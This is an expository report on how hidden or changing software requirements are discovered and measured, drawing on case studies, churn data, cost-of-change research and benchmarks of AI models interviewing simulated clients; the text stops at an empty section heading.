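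DNV inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to sail in international waters. When it set out to replace the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use, its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and every two or three months surveyors from that group tried new features in video calls. The developers still felt they were guessing. One had never been on a tanker, and the team had long been asking to visit a ship.

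For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) went aboard with surveyors from DNV. They interviewed nine people at the company, three of them surveyors, and shadowed seven surveyors for more than 80 hours. After a pilot visit to learn what to look for and ask about, they joined ordinary jobs chosen by DNV's scheduler. They wore the same safety gear as the crew, crawled through storage tanks, listened to phone calls on long drives and asked surveyors to explain choices they had just made. They wrote up their reflections straight afterwards, labelled passages in their notes and grouped the labels into themes. They then presented the results to surveyors and managers, who could correct misunderstandings.

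Some of the findings concerned software DNV had already built. Surveyors were supposed to use an application to record defects during the inspection. On board, they recorded things in short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew measured the gas in a tank. The application worked, but it took too many taps for such a break, and surveyors couldn't always find the right item because its name made no sense to them. They took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. DNV had also added a chat function to store discussions of difficult problems, hoping other surveyors could learn from them, but surveyors used it for easy questions and phoned each other about the hard ones.

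Other findings were about the job itself. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check every light certified for explosive environments, and found numerous faults. He credited experience and a "gut feeling". Surveyors take hints from the freshness of the paint, the tidiness of the deck or signs of stress in the crew. They also try to build a good relationship with the captain and crew, who open hatches and clear tanks for them. They all plan the day together over coffee on the bridge, looking at a printed drawing or the surveyor's screen. The developers didn't know their software was used in these conversations, and the surveyors hadn't mentioned it because they thought the social side of the job was irrelevant to developers.

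Sporsem and colleagues see the main value of a visit as understanding the work before anyone writes requirements. They don't draw up requirements such as letting several people read the screen at once, though an analyst might conclude that this is needed. They add that some of the work, such as the gut feeling, may be better left out of software.

The researchers interviewed three surveyors but spent days with seven others, so the comparison between interviewing and watching was uneven. Surveyors could also explain some of these things well once somebody had seen enough to ask. One said that a phone call causes fewer misunderstandings than writing. Observation may have worked partly by supplying better questions. But it also showed that the surveyors' work was more complicated and messier than they had described in interviews. Sporsem and colleagues argue that a few days aboard could have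 saved the developers many hours. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and DNV helped fund the research.

### Showing a draft

The textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* opens with an analyst asking a buyer what she wants from a new chemical-tracking system. The buyer can't describe it but says "I'll know it when I see it", a reply so common that analysts abbreviate it to IKIWISI. Boehm (2000), in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, shares Goguen's view that requirements emerge as people work together. If so, clients may need something to react to before they can describe what they want.

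A mock-up can be very crude. In Sweden, researchers and newspaper staff once built one of a future workplace from cardboard boxes, slide projectors and sketches, then acted out their jobs in it. When the performance broke down, they discussed why and changed the mock-up.

Elford, in *The Use of Software Prototypes for Requirements Capture*, recounts this example and describes a small study of his own. The Royal Navy's Fleet Air Arm planned an information system for its senior engineering managers. When developers asked the prospective users what they needed, very few could say anything pertinent. Elford then worked with six of them:

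1. He built a partly working prototype on a PC, based on a printed management report the officers already received every six weeks.
2. Each officer used it to answer eight questions set in a realistic scenario.
3. The officer then explored it freely while thinking aloud.
4. He filled in a questionnaire in his own time, adding any needs that had since occurred to him.
5. Elford built in some of the functions the officers had requested, and five of the six met for two hours to discuss the new version.

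In the individual sessions, the officers asked for ways to compare figures and to attach questions and comments to them. By the group meeting, they were discussing whether easier access to information would increase demand for it, and whether historical data would be worth the cost. Many important comments came from the questionnaires, so Elford recommends giving users time to reflect between sessions.

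The officers clearly found more to say, but they had also spent several sessions on the subject, and nobody gave a similar group the same amount of time in structured interviews. The prototype also influenced what they discussed. It displayed a report, and in the first sessions they talked mostly about what information to display, when and how. The colour delighted them, since the printed report was in black and white, but their delight doesn't show that they had needed colour.

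Reviews of elicitation experiments found no significant benefit from aids such as diagrams. Elford thinks that doing a small part of their job with the prototype brought out knowledge the officers couldn't describe. They couldn't have done that with a diagram, so the reviews don't necessarily contradict Elford.

### Proposing what nobody asked for

In *Eureka! Why analysts should invent requirements*, James Robertson (2002) argues that analysts, who often complain that customers didn't tell them the requirements, shouldn't expect customers to do so. He says analysts who invent requirements will create more valuable products. In *Point/Counterpoint* (Robertson and Heitmeyer, 2005), Connie Heitmeyer of the US Naval Research Laboratory disagrees, arguing that design is a job for system designers rather than analysts. Robertson argues his case without giving a count of invented requirements that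 clients kept.

Suzanne Robertson, who belongs to the same firm, tried something similar with Neil Maiden. They ran workshops for Eurocontrol, which oversees European airspace, on software to help controllers keep aircraft from colliding. Each half-day session had four stages. Participants looked at what they had agreed so far, then relaxed and listened to a guest, often from an unrelated field. Small groups then turned what they had heard into ideas, and finally everyone reviewed the ideas and revised the plan.

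The workshops' guest speakers included a textile expert, a musician and a chef who combined unusual ingredients. After the textile talk, participants borrowed the idea of elegance and proposed that the software should suggest solutions with few manoeuvres, which controllers could take pride in. After the chef's talk, they combined two earlier ideas into a display that controllers could rewind and fast-forward. The team had already gathered 50 requirements from interviews and brainstorming, and the workshops added 201 ideas. Maiden, Gizikis and Robertson (2004), in *Provoking creativity*, classed only 54 of those ideas as requirements. The rest contained varying amounts of design.

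Maiden, Ncube and Robertson (2007), in *Can Requirements Be Creative?*, followed the ideas further in a project on planning the use of British and European airspace. Nineteen people from Eurocontrol, air traffic services, the military and an airline attended a two-day workshop. They brainstormed, heard from a museum curator and a television scheduler, and listed 34 constraints on the system so that they could imagine removing each one. Without the existing route categories, for example, every route could stay open unless someone announced that it was closed.

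| Source of ideas | Ideas | Affected the specification | Affected it and were at least partly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 28 | 21 | 10 |
| Removing constraints | 94 | 68 | 18 |
| Museum talk | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Television talk | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 145 | 106 | 36 |

Eight months later, the project's two systems engineers rated 139 of the ideas. They thought 28 had a major effect on the specification and 78 had a smaller one. They considered only two completely new to the project and 40 partly new. Maiden and colleagues call almost 70% of the ideas creative, but they define a creative idea as both new and useful, and only 36 of the 139 (26%) met both conditions.

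Even the 106 are hard to interpret. The engineers were judging a specification their own team had written, with two of the researchers present. The count of ideas included advantages and disadvantages of removing a constraint, and one idea from the museum talk was to focus on the system's main goals. The workshop seems mostly to have drawn out what participants already knew but hadn't written down. That is useful, but because the participants were the project's own stakeholders, it is weak evidence on whether an outside analyst can invent requirements for them.

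### When the experts disagree

The participants in the air traffic workshops knew their field and agreed on much of it, but a project called SAMS depended on experts who lacked that agreement. SAMS aimed to detect early signs of dementia from how people used their home computers, and to advise them to see a doctor if their behaviour changed. The software team needed to know which changes mattered and why.

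The team invited six specialists in dementia and cognition to a half-day workshop in December 2014. Vocabulary was the first difficulty, because psychologists don't fully agree on what terms such as "attention" and "executive function" (roughly, planning and decision-making) mean, and medical researchers use them slightly differently. The specialists eventually settled on a list of mental abilities, but ran out of time before linking any of them to computer use. Facilitators wrote possible points of agreement on a flip chart, but these often provoked more disagreement.

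At a second workshop, two groups sorted cards describing mistakes, such as trying to paste text before copying any, by the stage of dementia they might indicate. The groups' answers differed, and the facilitators found that one group was judging whether a mistake pointed to only one impairment, while the other was judging how strongly it pointed to a given stage of the disease. The groups reached agreement after the facilitators stepped in. In a later questionnaire, the respondents unanimously identified only four kinds of behaviour as strong signs of impairment.

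The team had hoped for a complete account of how dementia shows itself in computer use, but got a partial one and six general goals for analysing the data, such as comparing each person with their own past behaviour. The specialists couldn't have supplied the rest because nobody knew it. When the team recorded 33 older people's computer use over nine months, ordinary variation was so large that no consistent pattern appeared. The specialists had warned that moods and holidays would affect the data, but nobody had foreseen how much. This trial of the software made separating ordinary variation from signs of disease a central requirement.

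The team could see the disagreement because there were six specialists. A single specialist would have given the team one definition of executive function and might not have mentioned that colleagues would dispute it. An AI that had read the whole literature could leave the team equally unaware of the dispute if it chose one definition and wrote it into the specification without comment.

### Whose needs are they?

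The main objection to letting specialists find needs is that they may substitute their own needs for the client's. The risk is lowest with observation, although the observer still decides what counts as a problem. It is higher with a prototype, because the client reacts to choices the specialist has already made, and highest with a direct proposal. DNV's chat function is a mild example. The company did want to keep its surveyors' knowledge, but the surveyors did not need a new way to talk to each other.

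Being able to say no protects a client from proposals she recognises as wrong. It works less well when she can't picture the result, as when office workers approved a plan for an awkward tabletop. It also works less well when a proposal merely sounds sensible, such as storing expert knowledge, which few managers would object to.

Trial use is a harder test. Boehm reports on student teams at the University of Southern California who built software for real clients. Of the 19 applications built between 1996 and 1999, clients were satisfied with 16 but used only seven, partly because changed circumstances had made five irrelevant. The figures show that a satisfied client may not have received something she needs, but they count whole applications, so they don't show which requirements survived trial use.

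Similarly, Boehm's own negotiation tool, WinWin, worked in over 100 negotiations with real clients, and several defence organisations tried it, but none adopted it for regular use. Its rules were too rigid, and it ran on Unix servers when most organisations had Windows. These problems emerged only in trial use, after the team had built the tool.

WinWin was itself an attempt at another safeguard, involving several stakeholders. Each stakeholder enters the conditions that would make the project a success for them, and the group then works through the conflicts, considers options and records its agreements. An idea favored by one specialist therefore has to be accepted by people with different interests. But people in a group don't always form their views independently. Nineteen people who have just heard the same talk about museums may like the same idea, and the SAMS specialists reached agreement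 only with the facilitators' help.

Recording where each requirement came from would help with all of these checks. Elford's table of the more important requirements listed which officer had raised each one and when. With such a table, the clinic owner could see which needs she had raised herself and which she had accepted at someone else's suggestion. She could then test the second group first, though a suggested need may still turn out to be hers.

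### What became of the proposals

Only one of the projects traced its ideas into a specification, and none reported whether users of the finished system valued them.

| Project | What the project kept | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| DNV surveyors | No count of requirements | Surveyors and managers broadly confirmed the findings |
| Navy information system | Some requested functions went into the second prototype; no count | Elford selected them; the officers approved the result |
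| Aircraft conflict software | Nobody traced the ideas into the final specification | Participants ranked the ideas |
| Airspace planning | 106 of 139 rated ideas affected the specification | The project's two engineers |
| Dementia detection | Six general goals and a partial model; no count | The project team |

Case reports like these can't be used to estimate how often a method finds needs that interviews missed. Aldave, Vara and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging creativity in requirements elicitation within agile software development*, searched 1,451 publications and found 17 relevant studies. They conclude that creative techniques can succeed in real projects, but that creativity isn't always enough to produce new requirements without engaged users, time and resources. However, a review inherits the bias of published cases towards successes, although the SAMS team was unusually frank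 about its failures.

None of these projects had a comparison group. Maiden and colleagues say theirs was too unusual for a controlled study. So we don't know what a well-prepared interviewer would have found in 80 hours with DNV's surveyors. The experiments that favoured structured interviews can't settle this, because they mostly counted facts people could state.

The specialists in these cases were all human, so the following predictions about AI are this report's own inference. An AI will find more of a client's unstated needs if it can observe work and show drafts than if it can only ask questions. If the AI proposes a need and the client accepts it, that will be weak evidence that she already had the need.

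Most AI systems will observe by reading records, which leave things out. An AI that studied DNV's chat logs would conclude that surveyors have only simple problems, because they discuss the harder ones by phone. At the clinic, it could find a patient's midnight reply about chest pain in the message history, but not the conversation in which the receptionist persuades a nervous patient to come in. The prediction would be weakened if an AI limited to well-chosen questions found as many needs in the same time as one that could also observe, or if clients continued to value the needs an AI had suggested as often as the ones they had raised themselves.

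## Project records and surveys on changing requirements

DNV's developers had already built their defect-recording application when researchers saw that surveyors had too little time on board to use it. Meeting a need discovered that late means changing what people had already agreed on. Companies log such changes to control budgets and schedules, and the logs show how often requirements change and sometimes why.

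### Measuring churn

Requirements churn, or requirements volatility, is the addition, removal and alteration of requirements after people first agreed them. The usual measure for a given period is

churn = (added + deleted + modified) ÷ number of requirements at the start

Suppose the clinic owner orders a new booking system and approves 100 requirements in January. By December, she and the developers have added 24, deleted 10 of the originals and changed another 14.

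| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | (24 + 10 + 14) ÷ 100 | 48% |
| Growth | (24 − 10) ÷ 100 | 14% |
| Original requirements deleted or altered | (10 + 14) ÷ 100 | 24% |

Someone could fairly describe any of these as how much the requirements changed, so a percentage quoted without its definition is nearly useless.

Requirements growth is often expressed as a monthly rate that compounds. A specification that grows by 2% a month is 27% longer after a year (1.02¹² ≈ 1.27), and one that grows by 5% a month is 80% longer. Erald Kulk, who wrote *Quantifying requirements volatility effects* (2008) with Chris Verhoef, told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that growth compounds because a change always brings further work.

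The formula gives the wrong total when someone enters churn as growth and ignores removals. The clinic made 48 changes in 12 months, or four a month. Treated as 4% monthly growth, that gives 160 requirements by December. The clinic actually has 114, because ten of the changes were removals and 14 were alterations, which don't affect the total. The compound growth rate is only 1.1% a month. That figure is also misleading, because nearly a quarter of the requirements the owner signed in January have since been removed or altered.

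Counting changes also treats them all as the same size. *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) lists ten change requests from one project. Together they took 123 person-days, ranging from three to 28 each, and four of them accounted for 96 of the total.

### Measured rates

One of the more detailed records comes from a company that Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, call GDS. It makes software that other developers use. They followed one release, a 16-month project in a product line where a release typically runs to about eight million lines of code and occupies some 120 developers. Staff submitted 78 change requests, of which 42 concerned requirements. Churn in 2002 ran as follows:

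| Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

The May peak came while staff were finishing their reviews of the written requirements. Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall rate of 6% and describe it as tolerable. This looks like an average of the monthly figures, not a total for the project. The monthly figures add up to about 41%, so if the number of requirements stayed roughly constant, the number of changes was about two-fifths of it. The rates in the table also vary too much to project from a single month. Compounding May's churn over a year would have predicted a specification more than six times its original length.

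Other published figures are rougher. Xia (2003), a seminar paper on cost estimation, puts the rate of change after requirements are first defined at between 1% and just over 3% a month. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) quotes two estimates of the share of original requirements that change by the end of a project. The estimate from the software measurement specialist Capers Jones is 20%, which fits reasonably well with Xia's range over a year. The other is 53%, from the consultancy the Standish Group. Standish also classed 52.7% of projects as "challenged", so the 53% may be a misreading of that number.

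Davis and colleagues also cite Yourdon and Young, who reported that projects ran late or over budget whenever changes exceeded 0.5 to 1% a month. GDS was far above that limit for most of the spring and summer. If Xia's range is right, almost every project is above it, so it can't be a useful warning sign.

Kulk's results suggest that how much growth a project can manage depends on its length. Jones regards growth of 2 to 5% as manageable, and the projects Kulk studied had similar rates, but some successful ones, often short, grew by 10 to 15%. Kulk doesn't give the period in the interview, but if the rates are monthly, a short project can grow faster than a long one and still grow less in total, which would explain the result. A three-month project growing at 12% a month ends up 40% larger, while a two-year project growing at 3% a month, within Jones's range, doubles. Kulk therefore added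 project length to Jones's model. Readers of the interview objected that the model measures growth in size rather than change, and that many other things make a project hard to control.

### Why requirements change

A requirement can change for four different reasons. The world may have changed, as when a new law forbids the clinic from mentioning a patient's condition in a text. The client may have learned something, perhaps realising from the first week's bookings that she cares more about filling gaps than about attendance. Her first statement may have been wrong because she forgot the paper diary. Or the people involved may never have agreed, as when the doctors want discreet messages and the receptionists want clear ones.

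The GDS forms allow a rough division along these lines. Nurmuliani and colleagues sorted the 37 requests that contained a single type of change by the reason for it, and those reasons can be grouped by cause:

| Cause | Reasons recorded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Market, strategy or resources | Enhancements (6), product strategy (4), obsolete functions (3), too few resources (1) | 14 |
| Developers understood the product better | Design improvement (12) | 12 |
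| First statement wrong, incomplete or unclear | Unclear wording (3), missing (2), redundant (2), erroneous (1) | 8 |
| Faults in earlier releases | Defect fixing (2) | 2 |
| Functions that conflicted | Resolving conflicts (1) | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable, especially the enhancements. The forms contained little information about the reasons for the requests, so the researchers had to check them against other documents and interviews. The eight requests in the third row are the clearest cases that a better first specification would have prevented. Better questions at the start might also have revealed some of the design improvements sooner, but not a change in the market.

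This record captures only the developers' learning. GDS's customers were spread over five continents and reached the project through marketing staff and support centres. The company also worked in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design and coding to field tests. If a customer changed her mind on seeing the software, the records would probably list the change as an enhancement to the next release.

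Clients' second thoughts are easier to see in a survey. For *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002) wrote to 430 Australian software companies and received 52 completed questionnaires about recent projects. Respondents rated how much requirements changed at each stage. Change was high during requirements analysis. Requirements also fluctuated at the end of prototyping, which Zowghi and Nurmuliani attribute to users changing their minds once they had seen an early version. Change then declined, apart from a slight rise during coding and in-house testing.

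Disagreement also mattered in this survey. Zowghi and Nurmuliani expected the answers to show three aspects of volatility: a changing business environment, unstable requirements and disagreement among the people involved. Statistical analysis supported only the last two, so the survey's measure of volatility leaves out changes in the business environment.

Projects with more volatility, measured this way, were less likely to finish on time (r = −0.41) or on budget (r = −0.31). These correlations account for about 17% of the variation in finishing on time and 10% in finishing on budget, so most of the variation is due to other factors. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because respondents answered from memory, and an executive whose project ran late has good reason to remember the client's changes. A late project also gives the client more time to make changes.

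*Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026), a case study, found several causes of changing requirements operating together in one company. Backlog items (short notes of work still to do) were inadequately described, corporate customers kept asking for changes, and a change in one unit forced changes in another. These forced changes make causes harder to count, because a single change of mind by a customer can appear in the records as several changes, most of them needed only because of the first.

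### Changes that nobody records

A log of changes to requirements documents can't show changes in what people need. Davis and colleagues note that needs may change without anybody noticing, that people's perception of their needs may change, and that somebody may or may not update the written requirements in response. A company can reduce churn to zero by refusing every change request, and then finish on schedule with software that fits outdated needs.

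They argue that written requirements should change about as much as the client's needs do. Too few changes leave the client with the wrong product, and too many, made out of vanity or weak leadership, waste money. They argue from definitions, illustrate the argument with graphs that have no scales, and offer no data on how often companies suppress useful changes. But the argument exposes a weakness in every rate above. GDS's churn fell to zero in November 2002, though its customers' needs presumably did not stop changing that month. The falling rate may mean only that changes had become unwelcome.

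The timing of a change matters too. In earlier work, Zowghi and Nurmuliani called volatility constructive before everyone signs the specification and possibly destructive afterwards. If an analyst uncovers twenty new needs in the second week, a log started in the first week will record high volatility, even though she has done her job well.

### What practitioners complain about

The largest survey in this field is NaPiRE, short for Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering. Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started it in 2012 because research on requirements lacked a general empirical basis, and they planned to repeat it every two years. According to *Requirements Engineering Practice and Problems in Agile Projects* (2017), more than 50 researchers from 23 countries had joined. *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs* (2017) reports that the 2014/15 run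 drew responses from 228 companies in 10 countries. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) analyses the problems, causes and effects across the full international data.

*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) covers 74 organisations in Brazil, each of which could name up to five critical problems. Communication problems ranked first and fourth. Between them were incomplete or hidden requirements and requirements that were too abstract, each named by 31 organisations (42%), though some may have named both. Twelve organisations ranked incomplete or hidden requirements as their worst problem, but only three ranked abstract ones that way. A developer who notices a vague requirement can ask about it, which is harder to do with a requirement that was never stated.

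The 42% is a share of organisations, not of projects or requirements, so it can't be compared with a churn rate. It also depends on what respondents noticed, because they can report a hidden requirement only after discovering it. A supplier may never learn of one if its clients quietly stop using the product. People also can't reliably identify the causes of their own problems. Someone who blames "communication" may have had a client who hadn't yet decided what she wanted, and more meetings wouldn't necessarily have helped. The survey is good evidence that practitioners in many companies regard unstated needs as a serious problem, but it doesn't reliably measure how much damage those needs do.

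### The Standish figures

People often cite the most famous numbers on software failure, from the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report, to show what poor requirements cost. The report gives an average cost overrun of 189% for challenged projects. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken report that they could not find a definition of this figure. Standish's own publications described it in three incompatible ways: as an overrun of 189%, as a final cost of 189% of the estimate (an overrun of 89%), and as an average that included cancelled projects. In a sample of 50 web documents that repeated the figure, half used the first meaning and half the second.

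Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33 or 34%. Standish left successful projects out of its average, but those made up only 16% of its sample, too few to explain the gap between its average and theirs.

How Standish chose its projects may explain more. According to a later Standish document, the firm had contacted a random sample of senior IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". Choosing executives at random doesn't produce a random sample of projects if the firm then asks for the bad ones. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it chose its projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving its business away for free. They conclude that nobody should rely on the number until Standish explains it, though they don't claim to have proved it wrong.

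Later editions add to the doubt, with Standish's average overrun falling to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% by 2002. InfoQ reports that the share of failed projects rose from 31% to 40% between 1994 and 1996 while overruns fell. It says Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was concerned enough to leave the 1996 survey unpublished while his team investigated. Johnson attributed the shifts to changes in the software industry, but critics suspected that the firm had changed its methods without disclosing it.

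Standish's definition of success would be a problem even with perfect sampling. It counts a project as successful if it is finished on time and on budget with every feature "as initially specified". A firm can therefore improve its results by padding its estimates. If the clinic owner sees a draft and drops a feature she no longer wants, her project doesn't count as a success, even though she is better off.

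A wider review, Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, still found that 60 to 80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30 to 40%. These figures show that people underestimate software projects, but not how much of the excess came from changes in requirements.

### What a late change costs

Many textbooks teach that a mistake in the requirements costs more to fix late in a project than early, often 50 or 100 times as much. This is plausible because changing one sentence in a specification can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, the tests for them and the manual. The claim is also the standard argument for thorough work on requirements before anyone writes code.

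Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve to its sources. Nearly every citation led to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work by him. Boehm relied on studies of large systems at four companies in the 1970s, and the data are no longer available. One later article listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used actual project data. Most of the others were invented examples or exercises. Boehm had also published evidence that the effect was much weaker in small projects.

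Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers logged their working time by the minute and recorded when each defect entered the product and when someone removed it. For defects that arose in the requirements, the times per fix were:

| Stage at which the team fixed it | Median, minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
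| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

These differences did not pass the researchers' statistical test, and nothing in the data resembles a fiftyfold rise, but the last two rows are higher than the rest. The test was strict, requiring 99% confidence and more than a small effect, and the times varied widely, so a two- or threefold increase in the final stages is quite possible.

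The study also has limits that matter for the clinic. A typical project had six people and lasted two months. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method built around finding defects early, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The researchers also averaged the times, dividing the time a developer spent on a review or test by the number of defects it found, so the results would largely hide one time-consuming defect found alongside nine trivial ones.

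Two other limits are more serious. First, a 13-minute fix is a correction, such as repairing a wrong rule. A client who decides she wants a different kind of booking system is asking for something much larger, and the ten change requests described earlier took between three and 28 days each. Second, the data stop at delivery, before customers start to depend on the software. Some of the steepest increases in the literature that Menzies and colleagues review compare early fixes with fixes after delivery, including ratios of 117 and 137 to one reported by engineers from IBM and Toshiba. Nobody can check those ratios, because the engineers didn't supply the data, but the new study doesn't contradict them.

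Menzies and colleagues claim only that the rule isn't universal. They suggest that it may hold for very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have weakened it, and they accept that some early decisions are still too expensive to reverse. In their example, an aircraft carrier's basic design has to be right early, but the software for its radar displays can change repeatedly as long as the connections between the parts stay fixed.

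### Specifying early or working in short cycles

These findings bear on an old argument about whether to write a full specification before building, or to build a small part, show it to the client, and then decide what to do next.

The GDS record gives some support to early specification, because the largest burst of changes came when people read the documents closely, before most of the code existed. A full specification can also help clients and suppliers avoid lawsuits. Capers Jones, whose firm supplies expert witnesses for these lawsuits, finds them remarkably alike. The client complains that the supplier never delivered what it promised, and the supplier complains that the client kept expanding the job. Jones traces these disputes to misunderstandings and ambiguous terms in the original contract.

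But a specification can include only what people already know, and many of GDS's changes came from things its developers learned later. Short cycles let developers learn such things sooner. If fixing a requirement during testing costs perhaps two or three times as much as fixing it at the start, building something that turns out to be wrong will often be cheaper than spending weeks trying to predict the client's reaction. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) concludes in a doctoral thesis that flexible methods, such as incremental development, may reduce the size of overruns. Kulk's fast-growing but successful projects were mostly short, which is consistent with that conclusion.

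None of this evidence comes from experiments that assigned projects to one method or the other. Companies probably choose short cycles more often for small products with an accessible client, and those projects would be easier under either method. Comparing churn can't settle which method works better either, because short-cycle projects often have no agreed list of requirements to count changes against. The USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering suggests counting changes to working functions for these projects instead. A team that changes a plan before building it would then record no churn, while a team working from a signed specification would have to record the same change.

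The records do support settling a requirement earlier if it would be harder to reverse. The clinic owner should settle early which company will hold her patients' records and who may read them, because moving the data later would be slow and a leak could not be undone. She can decide on the layout of the booking screen after she has seen a version of it. The wording of the reminders is easy to edit, so it can also wait, but only until the first batch goes out, because she can't change messages already sent.

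### What this predicts for goals given to an AI

These projects didn't involve giving goals to an AI, so the prediction here is this reference's inference. People will change some of the goals they give to an AI because they see results, however well the AI questioned them at the start. If the AI works for a long time on the first instruction alone, the result will drift from what the client would now want, even if the AI makes no mistakes. The client can't learn from results she hasn't seen, so she may not discover the gap until the end.

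AI should make the gap quicker to close where the work consists of drafts, code or plans. An owner who dislikes her new booking screen can have another within the hour, which strengthens the case for short cycles. But AI doesn't make actions in the world easier to reverse. It can rewrite a reminder in seconds, but it can't recall the 4,000 it sent this morning, or restore an appointment it cancelled once another patient has taken the slot. The study that found late fixes took little effort covered only work that nobody outside the project had started to use, whereas an AI with access to the clinic's phone system may affect people outside the project on its first day.

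The prediction would be wrong if people who saw partial results during long tasks rarely changed their requests, or if regular check-ins left them no more satisfied at the end than a single instruction did. It would also need revising if most of their changes corrected a poor first instruction, because better questions at the start could then prevent those changes.

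## Tests of AI systems that question their users

Better questions at the start could prevent some of the changes people make later, so it matters how well an AI asks them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Most of these benchmarks work in the same way:

1. The researchers write a full list of what a client wants and a short, vague request that leaves most of it out.
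2. The AI sees only the request and may ask questions.
3. A second language model plays the client. It has the full list, and it reveals an item only when the AI asks about it.
4. The AI's score depends on how many hidden items it brings out, or on how good its final plan or document is.

For the clinic, the hidden list might require that messages not name a diagnosis, that patients over 70 get a phone call, and that reminders go out two days ahead. An AI that asked only when to send the reminders would find one of the three items.

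### Interviews about websites

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 101 tasks in which an AI questions a user who wants a website. The tasks contain 632 requirements hidden from the AI, about six per site. In one task, the user asks for a site that searches for stocks and produces reports. The hidden requirements include searching by code or name, choosing the report's format, and a white background with navy components. The AI could ask one question per turn, for up to 20 turns.

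| Model | Average turns | Hidden requirements found | Found when reasoning before each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 7% |

Even the best model found less than a third of the hidden requirements, and the models often asked useful questions late in the interview. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns but found less than one hidden requirement per interview. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but didn't reliably find more requirements.

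DeepSeek V3.2 found almost half of the requirements about content and about how visitors use the site, but only 1% of those about visual style, and no other model did better on style. Style made up 202 of the 632 requirements, so a model that never asked about it could score at most 68%. One question about colours might have uncovered many of the missing style requirements. Showing the client a draft would also have helped, because a client who wanted navy would object to a green design.

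All seven models mostly raised new topics and seldom asked the user to clarify earlier statements. In the interviews that Ferrari and colleagues staged, the analyst's confusion often brought out things the client had left unsaid. A model that recognizes every term may uncover unstated information this way less often.

Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation.

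### Facts that only the client knows

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The simulated user knows things that are missing from the records, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today, although the records list 11:40. A model can't work out such facts from general knowledge. At the clinic, a similar fact would be that one of the doctors is leaving early.

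Some missing facts aren't worth asking about. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by the loss that the AI risks by not knowing whether it holds:

Δ = min over all plans x of max{ loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if the fact is true }

The loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. Each plan is judged by the worse of its two results, and the plan whose worse result is least bad is chosen. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is zero and asking can't improve the decision. An early return for vehicle 1 changes the best routes, while one for vehicle 2 sounds just as important but doesn't affect them. The researchers included decoys like the second to test whether the models could tell which facts mattered.

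| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Useful facts learned | Decoys learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's plans were nearly perfect when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of the problems. It learned useful facts only a little more often than decoys. On 17 larger problems, it asked roughly 11 questions per problem and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the decoys. Asking more questions didn't help much because the model chose them poorly.

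The user could reject a plan, and the model could then revise it up to twice. On the easy and medium problems, three of the four models ended close to the best plan. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. This fits the earlier prediction that showing people drafts uncovers needs that questions miss.

The test may understate what the models could learn from a real dispatcher. Its simulated user answers only questions about a specific object, so it reveals nothing when asked "Any other constraints?", although most people would answer by mentioning the 10:00 return. Three of the four models are also "Flash" versions, a label that usually marks a lighter model.

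### Do stronger models find out more or guess better?

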